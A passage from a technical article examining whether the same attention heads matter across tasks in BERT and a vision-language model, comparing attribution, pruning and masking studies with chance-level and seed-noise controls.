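In an extreme case, both tasks' top 43 heads all lie in the same six layers, which hold 72 heads, and each task's heads fall at random within those layers. The two sets will then share 43 × 43 / 72 = 25.7 heads on average, or 60%. That is about five standard deviations above the chance baseline of 12.8 (standard deviation 2.5), even though the tasks have only their layers in common. Knowing which heads matter for one task wouldn't help anyone guess which heads within those layers matter for the other.

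A layer-matched control fixes this. The researcher keeps the number of top heads that each task has in each layer, shuffles which heads they are within the layer, and counts the overlap again. Thousands of repetitions give a distribution to set the real overlap against. If task A has $a_\ell$ top heads in layer $\ell$ and task B has $b_\ell$, the average overlap under shuffling is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\frac{a_\ell\, b_\ell}{12}$$

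Pandey ran 10,000 such shuffles on each of eight models, and the observed overlap remained significant in all of them (p < 0.0001), so clustering by layer doesn't explain it.

The control is less informative when a layer is nearly full. If each task has ten of a layer's twelve heads in its top set, the two sets must share at least eight heads in that layer, and shuffling gives 8.3 on average. The real overlap can only be eight, nine or ten heads, so it can't differ much from the shuffled average.

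Even a layer-matched baseline can be too low for some questions, because a few heads may be useful for nearly any task. In Pandey's study, the important heads for unrelated sentiment and topic tasks overlapped at four to seven times the chance level. To show that inference and paraphrase detection have something specific in common, a study should find that their important heads overlap more than random sets do, and more than either task's heads overlap with those of an unrelated third task.

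### Random controls in a vision-language model

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, published in October, show how much the choice of control can matter. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images, and ranked its heads by how much attention each one sent to the relevant part of an image. They varied three choices:

- the question, which was either about a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or about an object ("Find the truck.");
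- the tokens whose attention they measured, which were those of the question, the last token of the prompt, or those of the generated answer;
- the images, which were comic panels or photographs.

This gave 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings. From each, Kadir and Sonntag took the top 100 heads, about 9% of the total, and tested them in two ways on 400 items. In the steering test, they forced the heads' attention towards the image region with the right answer or towards a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. In the masking test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image at all and measured how far that probability fell, minus any fall on a mismatched image. For each set, they used at least 20 random control sets with the same number of heads in every layer, excluding the discovered heads.

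None of the 12 discovered sets of heads steered significantly better than its layer-matched random controls. The set found using photographs, object questions and attention from the question's tokens had a steering score of 0.148, with a 95% confidence interval well above zero, but its random controls averaged 0.147, so the score alone is not evidence that the method found special heads. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. Comparing with only one random set, as two studies of similar heads did earlier in 2026 (one by Gandikota and Bau, the other by Park and colleagues), could therefore have made almost any result look good or bad.

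In the masking test, by contrast, the same set of heads scored 0.126, while 250 random sets averaged −0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.007. Kadir and Sonntag needed that many random sets because 20 can't give a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048, which is too high to stay significant after correcting for 12 tested settings.

They also tested whether heads selected in both of two settings matter more than heads selected in only one, which is close to the question about BERT. For six pairs of settings, they masked the shared heads and the setting-specific heads separately. Each effect below is the masking score minus the average score for 20 layer-matched random sets of the same number of heads.

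| What differs between the two settings | Attention measured from | Shared heads | Effect of masking them | Specific heads in each setting | Effects of masking them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Question | 91 | 0.036 | 9 | −0.001, 0.001 |
| Images | Last token | 80 | −0.003 | 20 | −0.003, 0.000 |
| Type of question | Question | 79 | 0.033 | 21 | 0.010, 0.005 |
| Type of question | Last token | 35 | −0.001 | 65 | −0.006, 0.005 |
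| Tokens | Question in one, answer in the other | 71 | 0.029 | 29 | 0.011, −0.004 |
| Tokens | Last token in one, answer in the other | 51 | −0.001 | 49 | 0.000, 0.013 |

Only the three effects around 0.03 are statistically significant, and all three are for shared heads. But the shared groups in those rows are two to ten times as large as the specific groups. When Kadir and Sonntag cut them down to random subsets of equal size, the effect disappeared (averages between −0.004 and 0.000). The experiment therefore can't show that a shared head matters more than a specific one. In the last-token rows, two settings share 80 heads that the model doesn't measurably need for these questions.

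The same problem would arise in BERT. If two tasks shared 30 of their top 43 heads, masking those 30 would probably do more harm than masking the other 13, simply because there are more of them.

### The ceiling set by seeds

The overlap expected by chance is the bottom of the scale, and noise in the scores keeps the upper limit below 100%. Kadir and Sonntag estimated their upper limit by scoring heads on two random halves of the same data, which shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. The median number of shared heads was 84 when they changed the images, 55 when they changed the type of question, and 49 when they changed the tokens. Chance would give about nine. Noise explains very little of those differences, and how the researchers measured attention mattered more than which images they used.

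Splitting the data in half measures only the noise from the choice of examples. Fine-tuned BERTs also differ by seed, and in pruning experiments, the heads kept for one task vary somewhat between seeds. Suppose two MNLI seeds share 30 of their top 43 heads, as do two SST-2 seeds, while an MNLI model and an SST-2 model share 24. Sharing 24 of 43 heads makes the tasks look quite different, but 24 is 80% of the 30 that two seeds of the same task share. That 80% overstates the similarity, because random sets would share 12.8 heads on average, or 43% of 30. Subtracting this chance level from both numbers gives (24 − 12.8) / (30 − 12.8), or 65%.

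For correlations, there is a standard correction that Charles Spearman devised in 1904. Treat a head's score in one model as a stable part due to the task plus a random part due to the seed. If the random parts of the two tasks are unrelated, they don't affect the covariance between the tasks, but they do increase the variance of each list, which lowers the correlation:

$$r_{\mathrm{observed}} = r_{\mathrm{true}} \times \sqrt{\mathrm{rel}_A \times \mathrm{rel}_B}$$

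A task's reliability, $\mathrm{rel}$, is the fraction of the variance in its head scores that is stable across seeds, and is estimated by the correlation between two seeds. If the seeds correlated at 0.8 for MNLI and 0.6 for SST-2, the expected correlation between an MNLI model and an SST-2 model would be $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.69$, even if both tasks relied on exactly the same heads to the same degree. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.45 / 0.69, or about 0.65.

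With two seeds per task, there are four possible cross-task correlations. Combining all four keeps the estimate from depending on which seed is numbered first. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes, Largely Determine Steady-State Protein Levels in Yeast* does the same with repeated laboratory measurements.

The correction can be very inaccurate when reliability is low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated psychological tests with realistic amounts of noise. In one example, a true correlation of 0.78 came out as 0.33. In another simulation, with a true value of 0.80, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Reducing the noise is better than correcting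 for it afterwards. If the noise is independent across seeds, averaging each head's score over five seeds would raise a reliability of 0.6 to about 0.88.

The formula also requires the noise in the two lists to be unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that measurement error can raise a correlation as well as lower it. This could be a problem for models trained on several tasks at once, like those of Li and colleagues, because both tasks' scores come from a single training run. A head that happens to become influential in that run may score high on both tasks, so the two could look more alike than they would across separate runs. Dividing by the reliabilities would make this error bigger.

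## Attribution scores compared across inference, paraphrase and sentiment

Michel and colleagues tested whether the same heads matter when the task stays fixed and only the text changes. They masked each head in turn in a single BERT fine-tuned on MNLI and measured accuracy on the matched and mismatched evaluation sets, which cover different genres. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one set tended to matter on the other. They found a similar result with the translation model when they compared news articles with Reddit comments.

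With a correlation of 0.5, the effects on one set account for only a quarter of the variance on the other, even though the model and task are the same. Noise could explain much of why the correlation isn't higher. Suppose that masking a head changes 100 of 10,000 answers, and that each change is equally likely to turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The head then has no real effect on accuracy, but the net change still has a standard deviation of 10 answers, or 0.1 percentage points. Most of BERT's heads have small effects, so noise of this size could easily make up half of the variance. The measured effects would then correlate at only 0.5 even if each head's true effect were exactly the same on both sets.

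The question and the three labels are the same in both sets, and the weights are identical, so the result doesn't support Michel and colleagues' suggestion that the most important heads are "universally" important. In a later blog post, they describe the finding more narrowly, as holding across domains within a task. They also pruned BERTs fine-tuned on SST-2 and MRPC, but they compared only how many heads each model could lose, not which ones.

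### Four datasets, four lists of scores

Hao and colleagues compared tasks in a paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in May 2021. They fine-tuned BERT-base-cased on MNLI, RTE, MRPC and SST-2, using the settings that Devlin and colleagues suggest. For each dataset, they calculated attribution scores for all 144 heads on 200 held-out examples. They compared the datasets' scores in pairs using Pearson's correlation coefficient.

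Hao and colleagues report that the important heads are highly correlated when two datasets pose similar problems. They call the heads "roughly consistent" across MNLI, RTE and MRPC, and find that the important heads for SST-2 differ from those for RTE and MRPC. They give no coefficients in the text for either finding. A quiz in FIU's *Self-Attention Attribution for Transformers*, a set of course notes on the paper, gives "close to 1" as the right answer for similar tasks, but the only other options are "close to 0" and "close to −1", so "close to 1" would also be the best answer for a correlation of 0.7.

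| Datasets compared | Judgement | Texts per input | Finding stated in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, RTE and MRPC | Inference, inference, paraphrase | Two in all three | Important heads roughly consistent |
| SST-2 and RTE | Sentiment, inference | One, two | Important heads differ |
| SST-2 and MRPC | Sentiment, paraphrase | One, two | Important heads differ |
| SST-2 and MNLI | Sentiment, inference | One, two | None |

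Hao and colleagues plot only four of the six possible pairs of datasets. They discuss how SST-2 differs from RTE and MRPC, but don't mention MNLI. Their stated evidence that inference and sentiment rely on different heads therefore comes from RTE, the smallest of the four datasets. If MNLI and RTE share their important heads, MNLI probably differs from SST-2 too. It doesn't have to, because one set of scores can correlate at 0.7 with each of two others that have zero correlation with each other.

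The attribution scores are imperfect, but they identify heads that affect the models' answers, so they are worth comparing across tasks. When Hao and colleagues removed the two heads with the highest attribution in every layer, 24 in all, accuracy fell drastically. Removing heads chosen by their average attention weights had a weaker effect.

### Which differences between the datasets could explain the result

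SST-2 differs from the other three datasets in the kind of judgement it requires, the number of texts per input, the source of its sentences and the amount of training data. It also differs from MNLI in the number of labels. The pattern across all four datasets makes some of these differences unlikely explanations.

The pattern of shared heads matches neither the number of labels nor the amount of training data. RTE, MRPC and SST-2 have two labels each and MNLI has three, so if the number of labels determined which heads matter, MNLI would be the exception. MNLI also has about 158 times as many training examples as RTE, yet Hao and colleagues group the two together, while SST-2 lies between them in size.

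The source of the sentences is harder to rule out as an explanation. MRPC and much of RTE come from the news, whereas SST-2 consists of film reviews. But MNLI ranges from fiction to telephone conversations and still groups with RTE and MRPC. Michel and colleagues' comparison of the matched and mismatched sets also suggests that much of the pattern remains when the genre changes, although they measured it by masking heads in a single model.

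That leaves the type of judgement and the number of texts, which these four datasets can't separate because SST-2 is both the only sentiment task and the only one with a single text. The result would look the same whether sentiment required its own heads or any single-text task did.

The number of input texts could easily affect attribution scores by itself. A head whose attribution score on MNLI comes from linking "boat" in the hypothesis to "ferry" in the premise has no second text to link to in a film review, so its score there depends on the links it can form within one sentence. Pre-training on paired texts may also have led some heads to specialise in comparing texts before fine-tuning.

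Input length could add to the difference. A head's score is the largest entry in its attribution matrix, which has 400 entries for a 20-token input and 1,600 for a 40-token input. A longer input therefore gives more chances for a large value. If this raised all heads' scores by the same factor, Pearson's coefficient wouldn't change. But the score of a head that always attends to the next token may rise less with input length than the score of a head that attends to matching words anywhere in the input.

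If the number of texts is responsible, the important heads for SST-2 should resemble those for AG News, the single-text topic task. If sentiment is responsible, they should resemble those for other sentiment datasets, including any that present a review as two texts. Li and colleagues come closer to separating these explanations by removing heads from a model trained on several tasks.

### Whether MRPC is an inference task

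Hao and colleagues describe MNLI, RTE and MRPC as all being about "entailment detection". This is debatable for MRPC, a paraphrase task, but defensible because two sentences with the same meaning entail each other. For example, "The ferry left the island at noon" entails "At noon the ferry departed from the island", and vice versa. A model could therefore detect a paraphrase by checking entailment in both directions.

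But when the first sentence entails the second but not the reverse, a model trained on RTE should answer yes, while a model that judges paraphrases should answer no, at least under a strict definition of paraphrase.

The meaning of the result depends on whether MRPC counts as an inference task. If it does, Hao and colleagues have shown that three versions of one task share their important heads. If it is a different task, they have found sharing between tasks. That is more interesting, but it weakens their own explanation, because it would then be clearer that the three datasets share a two-text format than that they require the same judgement.

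Hao and colleagues also don't measure task similarity independently of the heads. They define homogeneous tasks as those "solving similar problems" and group the datasets by description. If MRPC's important heads had differed from MNLI's, someone could have explained the difference just as easily by saying that paraphrase isn't entailment. Testing the claim properly would require ranking the pairs of tasks by similarity first and then checking whether the correlations follow that order.

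### What a strong correlation could consist of

The agreement among MNLI, RTE and MRPC could have causes unrelated to the tasks. For example, all four models start from the same checkpoint, so a head that every fine-tuned BERT needs would raise every correlation. The SST-2 comparison acts as a control. If a few such heads were enough to produce a strong correlation, SST-2 and RTE should have correlated strongly too. The agreement among the other three datasets must therefore involve something they don't share with SST-2, though it needn't involve individual heads.

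It could involve whole layers instead. Heads in influential layers will tend to get higher attribution scores, and Hao and colleagues describe no step that puts the layers on a common scale. Let $w$ be the share of the variance in head scores that comes from differences between layer averages, and suppose it is the same for both tasks. The correlation across all 144 heads is then

$$r = w\, r_{\mathrm{between}} + (1-w)\, r_{\mathrm{within}}$$

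where $r_{\mathrm{between}}$ is the correlation of the layer averages, and $r_{\mathrm{within}}$ is the correlation of the heads' deviations from those averages. If $w$ is 0.6 and two tasks have the same influential layers but unrelated heads within them, the overall correlation is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Tasks that compare two texts might well depend on the same layers. Reporting the two parts separately would show how much of the agreement concerns particular heads.

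A head can also score high for reasons that have little to do with inference. Hao and colleagues extracted the links that contributed most to the models' decisions and used them to build misleading inputs. Adding one such pattern to the premise reduced the MNLI model's accuracy on entailment examples from 82.87% to 0.8%. They conclude that fine-tuned models rely too much on certain word patterns. A head's attribution score comes from its strongest link, so a head that carries one of these patterns could rank near the top. If MNLI and RTE contain similar patterns, their models could share important heads because both rely on the same shortcut. Researchers could test this by checking whether the patterns that fool the MNLI model also fool the RTE model.

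### Seeds and the uncertain result for SST-2

Hao and colleagues don't mention repeating the comparison with other seeds, and they give no confidence intervals for the correlations. The missing intervals probably matter less. For 144 heads, the standard formula gives a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.93 around a correlation of 0.9, and 0.14 to 0.44 around a correlation of 0.3, which is narrow enough to tell a strong correlation from a weak one. However, the formula assumes that the heads are independent and that their scores are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when a few heads score far above the rest. It also ignores variation between seeds.

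The lack of repeat runs is a bigger problem for the SST-2 finding than for the agreement among the other three datasets. Random differences between fine-tuning runs usually lower a correlation, so a high correlation between two separately trained models is hard to explain as noise. If MNLI and RTE correlate at 0.9, for example, Spearman's formula implies that the reliabilities of the two lists of scores multiply to at least 0.81. Neither reliability can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.81. A strong correlation between tasks is therefore indirect evidence that both tasks' scores are stable.

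There is no such evidence for SST-2, because Hao and colleagues report no strong correlation between its scores and those of another dataset. If, for example, two SST-2 models with different seeds correlated at only 0.4, and two RTE models at 0.9, we would expect noise alone to limit the correlation between the two tasks to 0.6. The important heads for SST-2 might therefore differ from those for RTE partly because they vary between SST-2 models. Scoring a second SST-2 model with a different seed would test this.

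The number of examples is less of a worry, because averaging over 200 of them reduces the random error in a head's score to about 7% of the spread between individual examples. Scoring a second sample of 200 would check this, but it wouldn't show how scores vary between seeds, because the model would be the same.

### Whether fine-tuning selects the heads

Hao and colleagues conclude that "the same subset of attention heads is fine-tuned for similar tasks". This is a claim about what fine-tuning changes, but they measured importance only after fine-tuning. A head could be important in both an MNLI model and an RTE model because it was already useful in the pretrained checkpoint and fine-tuning barely changed it.

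To see how far this could go, write a head's score on each task as a part $b$ that it would have had without any change to the heads, plus a part that fine-tuning adds:

$$s_A = b + c_A, \qquad s_B = b + c_B$$

If $c_A$ and $c_B$ have equal variance and are unrelated to each other and to $b$, the correlation between the tasks is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

When the variance of $b$ is three times that of $c$, this equals 0.75, even though the changes fine-tuning made for one task are unrelated to those it made for the other.

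The SST-2 result is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which $b$ is the same for every kind of input, because SST-2 would then correlate with RTE as well. But $b$ could depend on the number of texts in the input. Heads that link two texts in the checkpoint would then have high scores on MNLI, RTE and MRPC before any fine-tuning, and low scores on SST-2. This would produce the whole pattern that Hao and colleagues report, even if fine-tuning had not selected any heads.

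A pre-trained baseline would help to test this. The checkpoint has no classifier for these tasks, so it can't give a probability for the correct label, but a researcher could train only the classifier and keep the rest of BERT frozen. Attribution scores from that model would estimate $b$ for each task. If the MNLI and RTE scores already correlated strongly with each other, and the SST-2 scores didn't correlate strongly with either, the conclusion about fine-tuning would lose most of its support. The baseline would be imperfect because frozen BERT performs the tasks less well, which would affect the scores.

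### Evidence from other datasets

Comparing more tasks could show whether important heads fall into separate groups or overlap by degrees. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* suggests they overlap by degrees, at least in a generative model. Its rankings of heads by importance correlated positively for every pair of tasks, but apparently less strongly for pairs that included ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task with long texts that requires common sense. This pattern appeared with and without worked examples in the prompt. The paper doesn't replicate Hao and colleagues' study, because its model had the same weights for every task and received its instructions through the prompt. But important heads can differ between tasks and still overlap more than chance would predict, so calling SST-2's important heads "different" doesn't establish how different they are.

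A direct replication would need at least two sentiment datasets, a single-text task without sentiment, and several seeds of each. Hao and colleagues report that computing attribution scores takes about one second for a 128-token sequence on a graphics processor of the time, so 200 examples would take a little over three minutes. With five seeds on each of seven datasets, scoring all 35 models would take about two hours.

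## Which heads survive pruning on each task

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Sai Prasanna, Anna Rogers and Anna Rumshisky fine-tuned BERT-base with five seeds on each of GLUE's nine tasks. They then removed as much of each fine-tuned model as they could without losing too much performance, and recorded which heads survived. Using several seeds helps to separate differences between tasks from differences between training runs.

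Seven of the nine tasks are the GLUE datasets described earlier. The other two are CoLA, in which the model judges whether a single sentence is acceptable English, and WNLI, an inference dataset with fewer than 1,000 training examples.

### Pruning to 90% of performance

Prasanna and colleagues scored heads by sensitivity and normalised the scores within each layer, as Michel and colleagues did. They scored feed-forward blocks similarly, by how fast the loss changes when a block's output is scaled. At each step they masked the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and one feed-forward block, with no retraining in between. They stopped when removing any more heads or blocks would have taken the model below 90% of its original performance.

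The same evaluation data was used to score the heads and to test the pruned models. The surviving parts, called the "good" subnetwork, therefore suit that data and may not be the best choice for new examples.

| Task | Score of the intact model | Score from guessing the commonest label | Surviving heads, average | Standard deviation across seeds | Heads surviving in all five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
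| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.35 | 95.0 | 5 | 40 |
| RTE | 0.63 | 0.53 | 74.0 | 36 | 11 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.51 | 85.2 | 8 | 31 |
| MRPC | 0.84 | 0.68 | 89.4 | 9 | 28 |
| QQP | 0.91 | 0.63 | 78.2 | 16 | 23 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.02 | 76.8 | 8 | 24 |
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 67.0 | 16 | 19 |
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.00 | 92.2 | 19 | 34 |

The scores are accuracies, except for STS-B and CoLA, where they are correlation coefficients. WNLI is missing because the 90% rule didn't work for it. The fine-tuned WNLI models were right only 34% of the time, while always choosing the more common label would have scored 56%. Pruning could therefore remove every head without violating the rule, and it did so in four of the five models.

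RTE has a milder version of the same problem. Ninety per cent of 0.63 is 0.57, only four points above guessing, so a pruned RTE model could meet that threshold after losing most of what it had learned. This may be why the number of surviving heads varies so much between RTE seeds.

Many heads also survive pruning on the other tasks. On MNLI, about two thirds do, so a surviving head isn't necessarily one of the most important.

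### How far seeds of one task agree

Prasanna and colleagues measured the agreement between seeds with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for several raters who sort the same items into categories. Here the five seeds are the raters, and they sort each head into "kept" or "pruned":

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$\bar P$ is the proportion of heads on which two seeds agree, averaged over all pairs of seeds. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the usual number of heads were kept at random for each seed. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

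Kappa for MNLI can be calculated from each head's survival rate, which the paper gives. Of the 144 heads, 40 survived in all five seeds, 7 in none, and 97 in some. Two seeds give the same result for 96 heads on average, so the observed agreement $\bar P$ is 0.667. Since 66% of heads survive, the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is 0.66² + 0.34², or about 0.551. Kappa is (0.667 − 0.551) / (1 − 0.551) = 0.26. Across tasks, Prasanna and colleagues report values from 0.15 to 0.32.

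The paper attributes the low agreement to the distribution of the importance scores. In the plotted example, from the first pruning step on CoLA, most heads have similarly low scores. Pruning must remove some of these heads and keep others, so a tiny difference between two fine-tuned models can decide which ones survive. The paper concludes that the surviving subnetworks depend more on the random initialization than on how useful particular pretrained weights are for a task.

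On MNLI, 40 heads survived pruning under all five seeds. If each seed had kept 95 heads at random, about 18 would have survived all five times. Prasanna and colleagues call such heads super-survivors, a term that also covers feed-forward blocks that survive under every seed. BERT seems to have a core of heads that MNLI models reliably use, plus a larger group that survives mostly by chance.

### Overlap between tasks

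The next table compares the number of heads that survive on both tasks with the number expected by chance, which is the product of the two set sizes divided by 144. The overlaps for all surviving heads are averages over five seeds.

| Tasks | Surviving heads in common | By chance | Super-survivor heads in common | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI and RTE | 55.0 | 48.8 | 7 | 3.1 |
| MNLI and QNLI | 62.4 | 56.2 | 14 | 8.6 |
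| RTE and QNLI | 52.0 | 43.8 | 5 | 2.4 |
| MNLI and SST-2 | 50.4 | 44.2 | 9 | 5.3 |
| RTE and SST-2 | 35.0 | 34.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| QNLI and SST-2 | 40.2 | 39.6 | 5 | 4.1 |
| MRPC and MNLI | 64.4 | 59.0 | 17 | 7.8 |
| MRPC and QQP | 52.2 | 48.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| MRPC and SST-2 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 4 | 3.7 |
| CoLA and SST-2 | 49.6 | 42.9 | 6 | 4.5 |

MNLI shares 6.2 more surviving heads with each of SST-2, RTE and QNLI than expected by chance. By this measure, MNLI is no closer to RTE, the other inference task, than to SST-2, which is sentiment classification. RTE and QNLI each overlap with SST-2 almost exactly as much as random sets of heads would.

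MNLI and SST-2 models have only six more surviving heads in common than expected by chance, but even two MNLI models with different seeds have only 8.3 more (71 on average, against 62.7 by chance). Changing the task from MNLI to SST-2 therefore reduces the overlap only slightly more than changing the seed does.

The chance values are approximate because the number of surviving heads varies between seeds. This could shift the value for RTE and SST-2 by up to three heads in either direction, and the values for MNLI by no more than one. For a single pair of models, the overlap between random sets of these sizes has a standard deviation of about three heads, and averaging over five seeds reduces it. Matching the random sets to the number of surviving heads in each layer, to account for clustering by layer, raises the chance value by at most one head for the pairs among MNLI, RTE and QNLI.

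Some heads survive pruning in almost every run. Layer 4, head 1 survived in 39 of the 40 runs on the eight tasks in the table, while the average head survived in about 23. Two heads in layer 11 survived in only four runs.

### Whether the type of task matters

Prasanna and colleagues conclude that the overlaps don't seem to depend on the type of task. For example, MRPC shares fewer heads with QQP, the other paraphrase task, than with MNLI (52.2 versus 64.4). But MNLI keeps about 17 more heads than QQP, which alone would account for 10.4 of the 12.2-head difference. The remaining 1.8 heads are too few to support a conclusion.

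Starting from QQP instead of MRPC reverses the order. QQP shares more heads with MNLI (54.6) than with MRPC (52.2), but its overlap with MRPC is further above chance (3.7 heads, compared with 3.0 for MNLI). It isn't clear that paraphrase tasks have their own heads, but this example isn't good evidence against it either.

The pattern is clearer when the tasks are grouped by number of input texts. On average, two sentence-pair tasks share 5.4 more surviving heads than chance predicts. The average excess is 2.8 heads between CoLA and a sentence-pair task, and 1.9 between SST-2 and a sentence-pair task. Excluding MNLI lowers the SST-2 average to 1.0. SST-2's largest excess is 6.7 heads, with CoLA, the only other single-sentence task.

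Relative to chance, super-survivor heads overlap more among the sentence-pair tasks than between those tasks and SST-2. The total overlap across the 15 pairs of sentence-pair tasks is 2.2 times what would be expected by chance, compared with 1.2 times for SST-2 paired with each of the six sentence-pair tasks. CoLA and SST-2 share six super-survivor heads, which isn't convincingly more than the 4.5 expected by chance.

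Prasanna and colleagues published the counts used here but didn't make these comparisons. Two single-sentence tasks are too few to show whether the overlap depends on task format, and the 28 task pairs aren't independent, because each task appears in seven of them. Still, the data don't rule out such a dependence, and MNLI's overlap with SST-2 is the main exception to it.

### Retraining what pruning removed

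A head can matter to a trained model without being necessary for the task. To test this, Prasanna and colleagues reset subnetworks to their pretrained weights and fine-tuned them again with the rest of the model masked. If a task needs particular heads, a subnetwork without them should do worse even after this second fine-tuning.

The most informative version compares three subnetworks of equal size that have no parts in common. The first contains only super-survivors, both heads and feed-forward blocks. The "bad" subnetwork contains the parts least likely to survive pruning, and the random one comes from what is left. For MNLI, each contains about 26% of the model's weights, and for SST-2 about 13%. The results for six of the tasks are:

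| Model | MNLI | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | STS-B | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Super-survivors, not retrained | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Super-survivors, retrained | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Random, retrained | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| "Bad", retrained | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

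On MNLI and SST-2, the choice of subnetwork to retrain makes almost no difference. The parts of BERT that MNLI models use least can learn the task as well as the parts they use most. Neither task seems to require its super-survivors.

The larger subnetworks keep everything that survived pruning in a given run. Before retraining, the surviving parts score 0.84 on SST-2, compared with 0.69 for a random selection of the same size and 0.62 for a "bad" one, so the trained model does depend on the surviving parts. After retraining, the three score 0.87, 0.89 and 0.86, which suggests that the model uses those parts but doesn't need them. The pattern is the same on MNLI, where the scores are 0.76, 0.64 and 0.60 before retraining and 0.80, 0.79 and 0.80 after it. At this size, the "bad" selection includes some surviving parts because too few parts were pruned to fill it.

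QNLI, STS-B and CoLA are exceptions. On STS-B, the retrained super-survivors reach a correlation of 0.80, while the alternatives stay close to zero. These tasks might need particular heads, but the subnetworks also differ in their feed-forward blocks, which could explain the gap. Retraining with the same blocks and different heads would test whether the choice of heads matters.

In a later article with the same title, Rogers offers two explanations for the good results of random subnetworks. Most parts of BERT may be redundant, so that almost any large subset contains the same information. Or the parts may differ, but the importance scores may not be sensitive enough to detect it. The gaps before retraining count against the second explanation, at least in its strongest form, because they show that the scores identify parts that the trained models use.

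On both MNLI and SST-2, it matters little which parts of BERT are kept once the pruned model is retrained, so the overlap between the heads that survive on the two tasks is a property of the trained models rather than a requirement of the tasks.

### Masks on individual weights

Prasanna and colleagues also pruned individual weights, removing those closest to zero anywhere in the model. The resulting subnetworks were much more stable. In layer 1, head 1, for example, 42% of the weights survived on MNLI, 43% on QNLI, 44% on RTE and 41% on STS-B, and the differences between seeds were about three percentage points or less.

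We can learn little about the tasks from this similarity. Rogers attributes it to pre-training, which largely determines how big each weight is. Fine-tuning apparently changes the weights too little to alter which ones are smallest, so any two tasks would produce similar masks. A sensitivity score depends on the task's loss, so it can vary more between tasks.

Even if two tasks have similar masks, a mask found on one may not work on the other. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*. They trained BERT-base on a source task, removed the smallest 10% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their pretrained values, and repeated this until 70% of the weights were gone. They then trained the remaining 30% on a different task with a new classifier. They counted a transfer as successful if the mask did at least as well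 as one found on the target task.

The eleven source tasks were the nine in GLUE, the question-answering dataset SQuAD, and masked language modelling, the word-prediction task from BERT's pre-training. Only three produced masks that transferred to more than two other tasks. The mask from masked language modelling transferred to all the other tasks, MNLI's to four and SQuAD's to three. MRPC's mask transferred to one and WNLI's to none. With a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points, seven source tasks produced masks that transferred to at least half of the others, so many of the failures were narrow.

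Chen and colleagues found that transfer seemed to improve with the size of the source task's training set. They saw no sign that it depended on whether the tasks involved sentence pairs, single sentences or question answering. But larger datasets also meant longer training. Each round on MNLI took almost 37,000 steps, compared with 345 on MRPC, so the amount of training could explain the result as well as the number of examples.

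The masks from the fine-tuning tasks had a large fraction of their pruned weights in common. The mask from masked language modelling differed more from the rest, yet it transferred best, which suggests that overlap is not good evidence that two tasks can use the same subnetwork. Some of the overlap between the fine-tuning masks would arise by chance, since two random masks that each remove 70% of the weights have, on average, 70% of their removed weights in common.

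After retraining, the choice of individual weights matters more than the choice of whole heads and blocks. On MNLI, the selected 30% of weights reached 82.6% accuracy, about the same as the full model, while a random 30% reached 67.5%. With whole heads and blocks, Prasanna and colleagues found almost no difference on MNLI between the best and worst selections. Moving MNLI's surviving heads to SST-2 and retraining would therefore be a weak test of sharing, because nearly any set of heads would probably do well.

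### Agreement and conflict with the attribution study

The pruning results are closer to those of Hao and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both studies, MRPC is close to MNLI. In the pruning study, these two tasks share more surviving heads and more super-survivor heads than any other pair. Hao and colleagues also found that SST-2's important heads differ from those for RTE and MRPC. In the pruning study, SST-2's overlap with RTE is at chance level, and its overlap with MRPC is only slightly higher.

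The two sets of results differ more on how strongly similar tasks agree. Hao and colleagues report high correlations among MNLI, RTE and MRPC, but the surviving heads for these tasks overlap by only about five or six heads more than chance predicts. The most likely reason is the choice of statistic. A few heads with extreme scores can largely determine Pearson's coefficient, whereas counting survivors gives every head equal weight, including the many whose scores were nearly tied when pruning kept some and removed others. The super-survivors, which exclude most of the heads that survived by chance, overlap at about twice the chance level for these three tasks.

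Other differences in method could contribute:

- Hao and colleagues ranked heads by attribution, and Prasanna and colleagues ranked them by sensitivity.
- Only Prasanna and colleagues describe normalising the scores within each layer, so shared layers could have raised the correlations in the attribution study.
- Removing feed-forward blocks changes which heads the model relies on, and the two tasks in a comparison may have lost different blocks.
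- The studies started from different checkpoints, since Prasanna and colleagues used the version of BERT-base that drops capital letters.

The overlap between MNLI and SST-2 is harder to interpret. It is the only clear overlap between a sentence-pair task and SST-2 in the pruning study, and Hao and colleagues give no result for this pair. Calculating both studies' scores for the same fine-tuned models, with several seeds per task, would show whether the overlap depends on the method.

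## Removing one task's heads from a model trained on several, and what task similarity predicts

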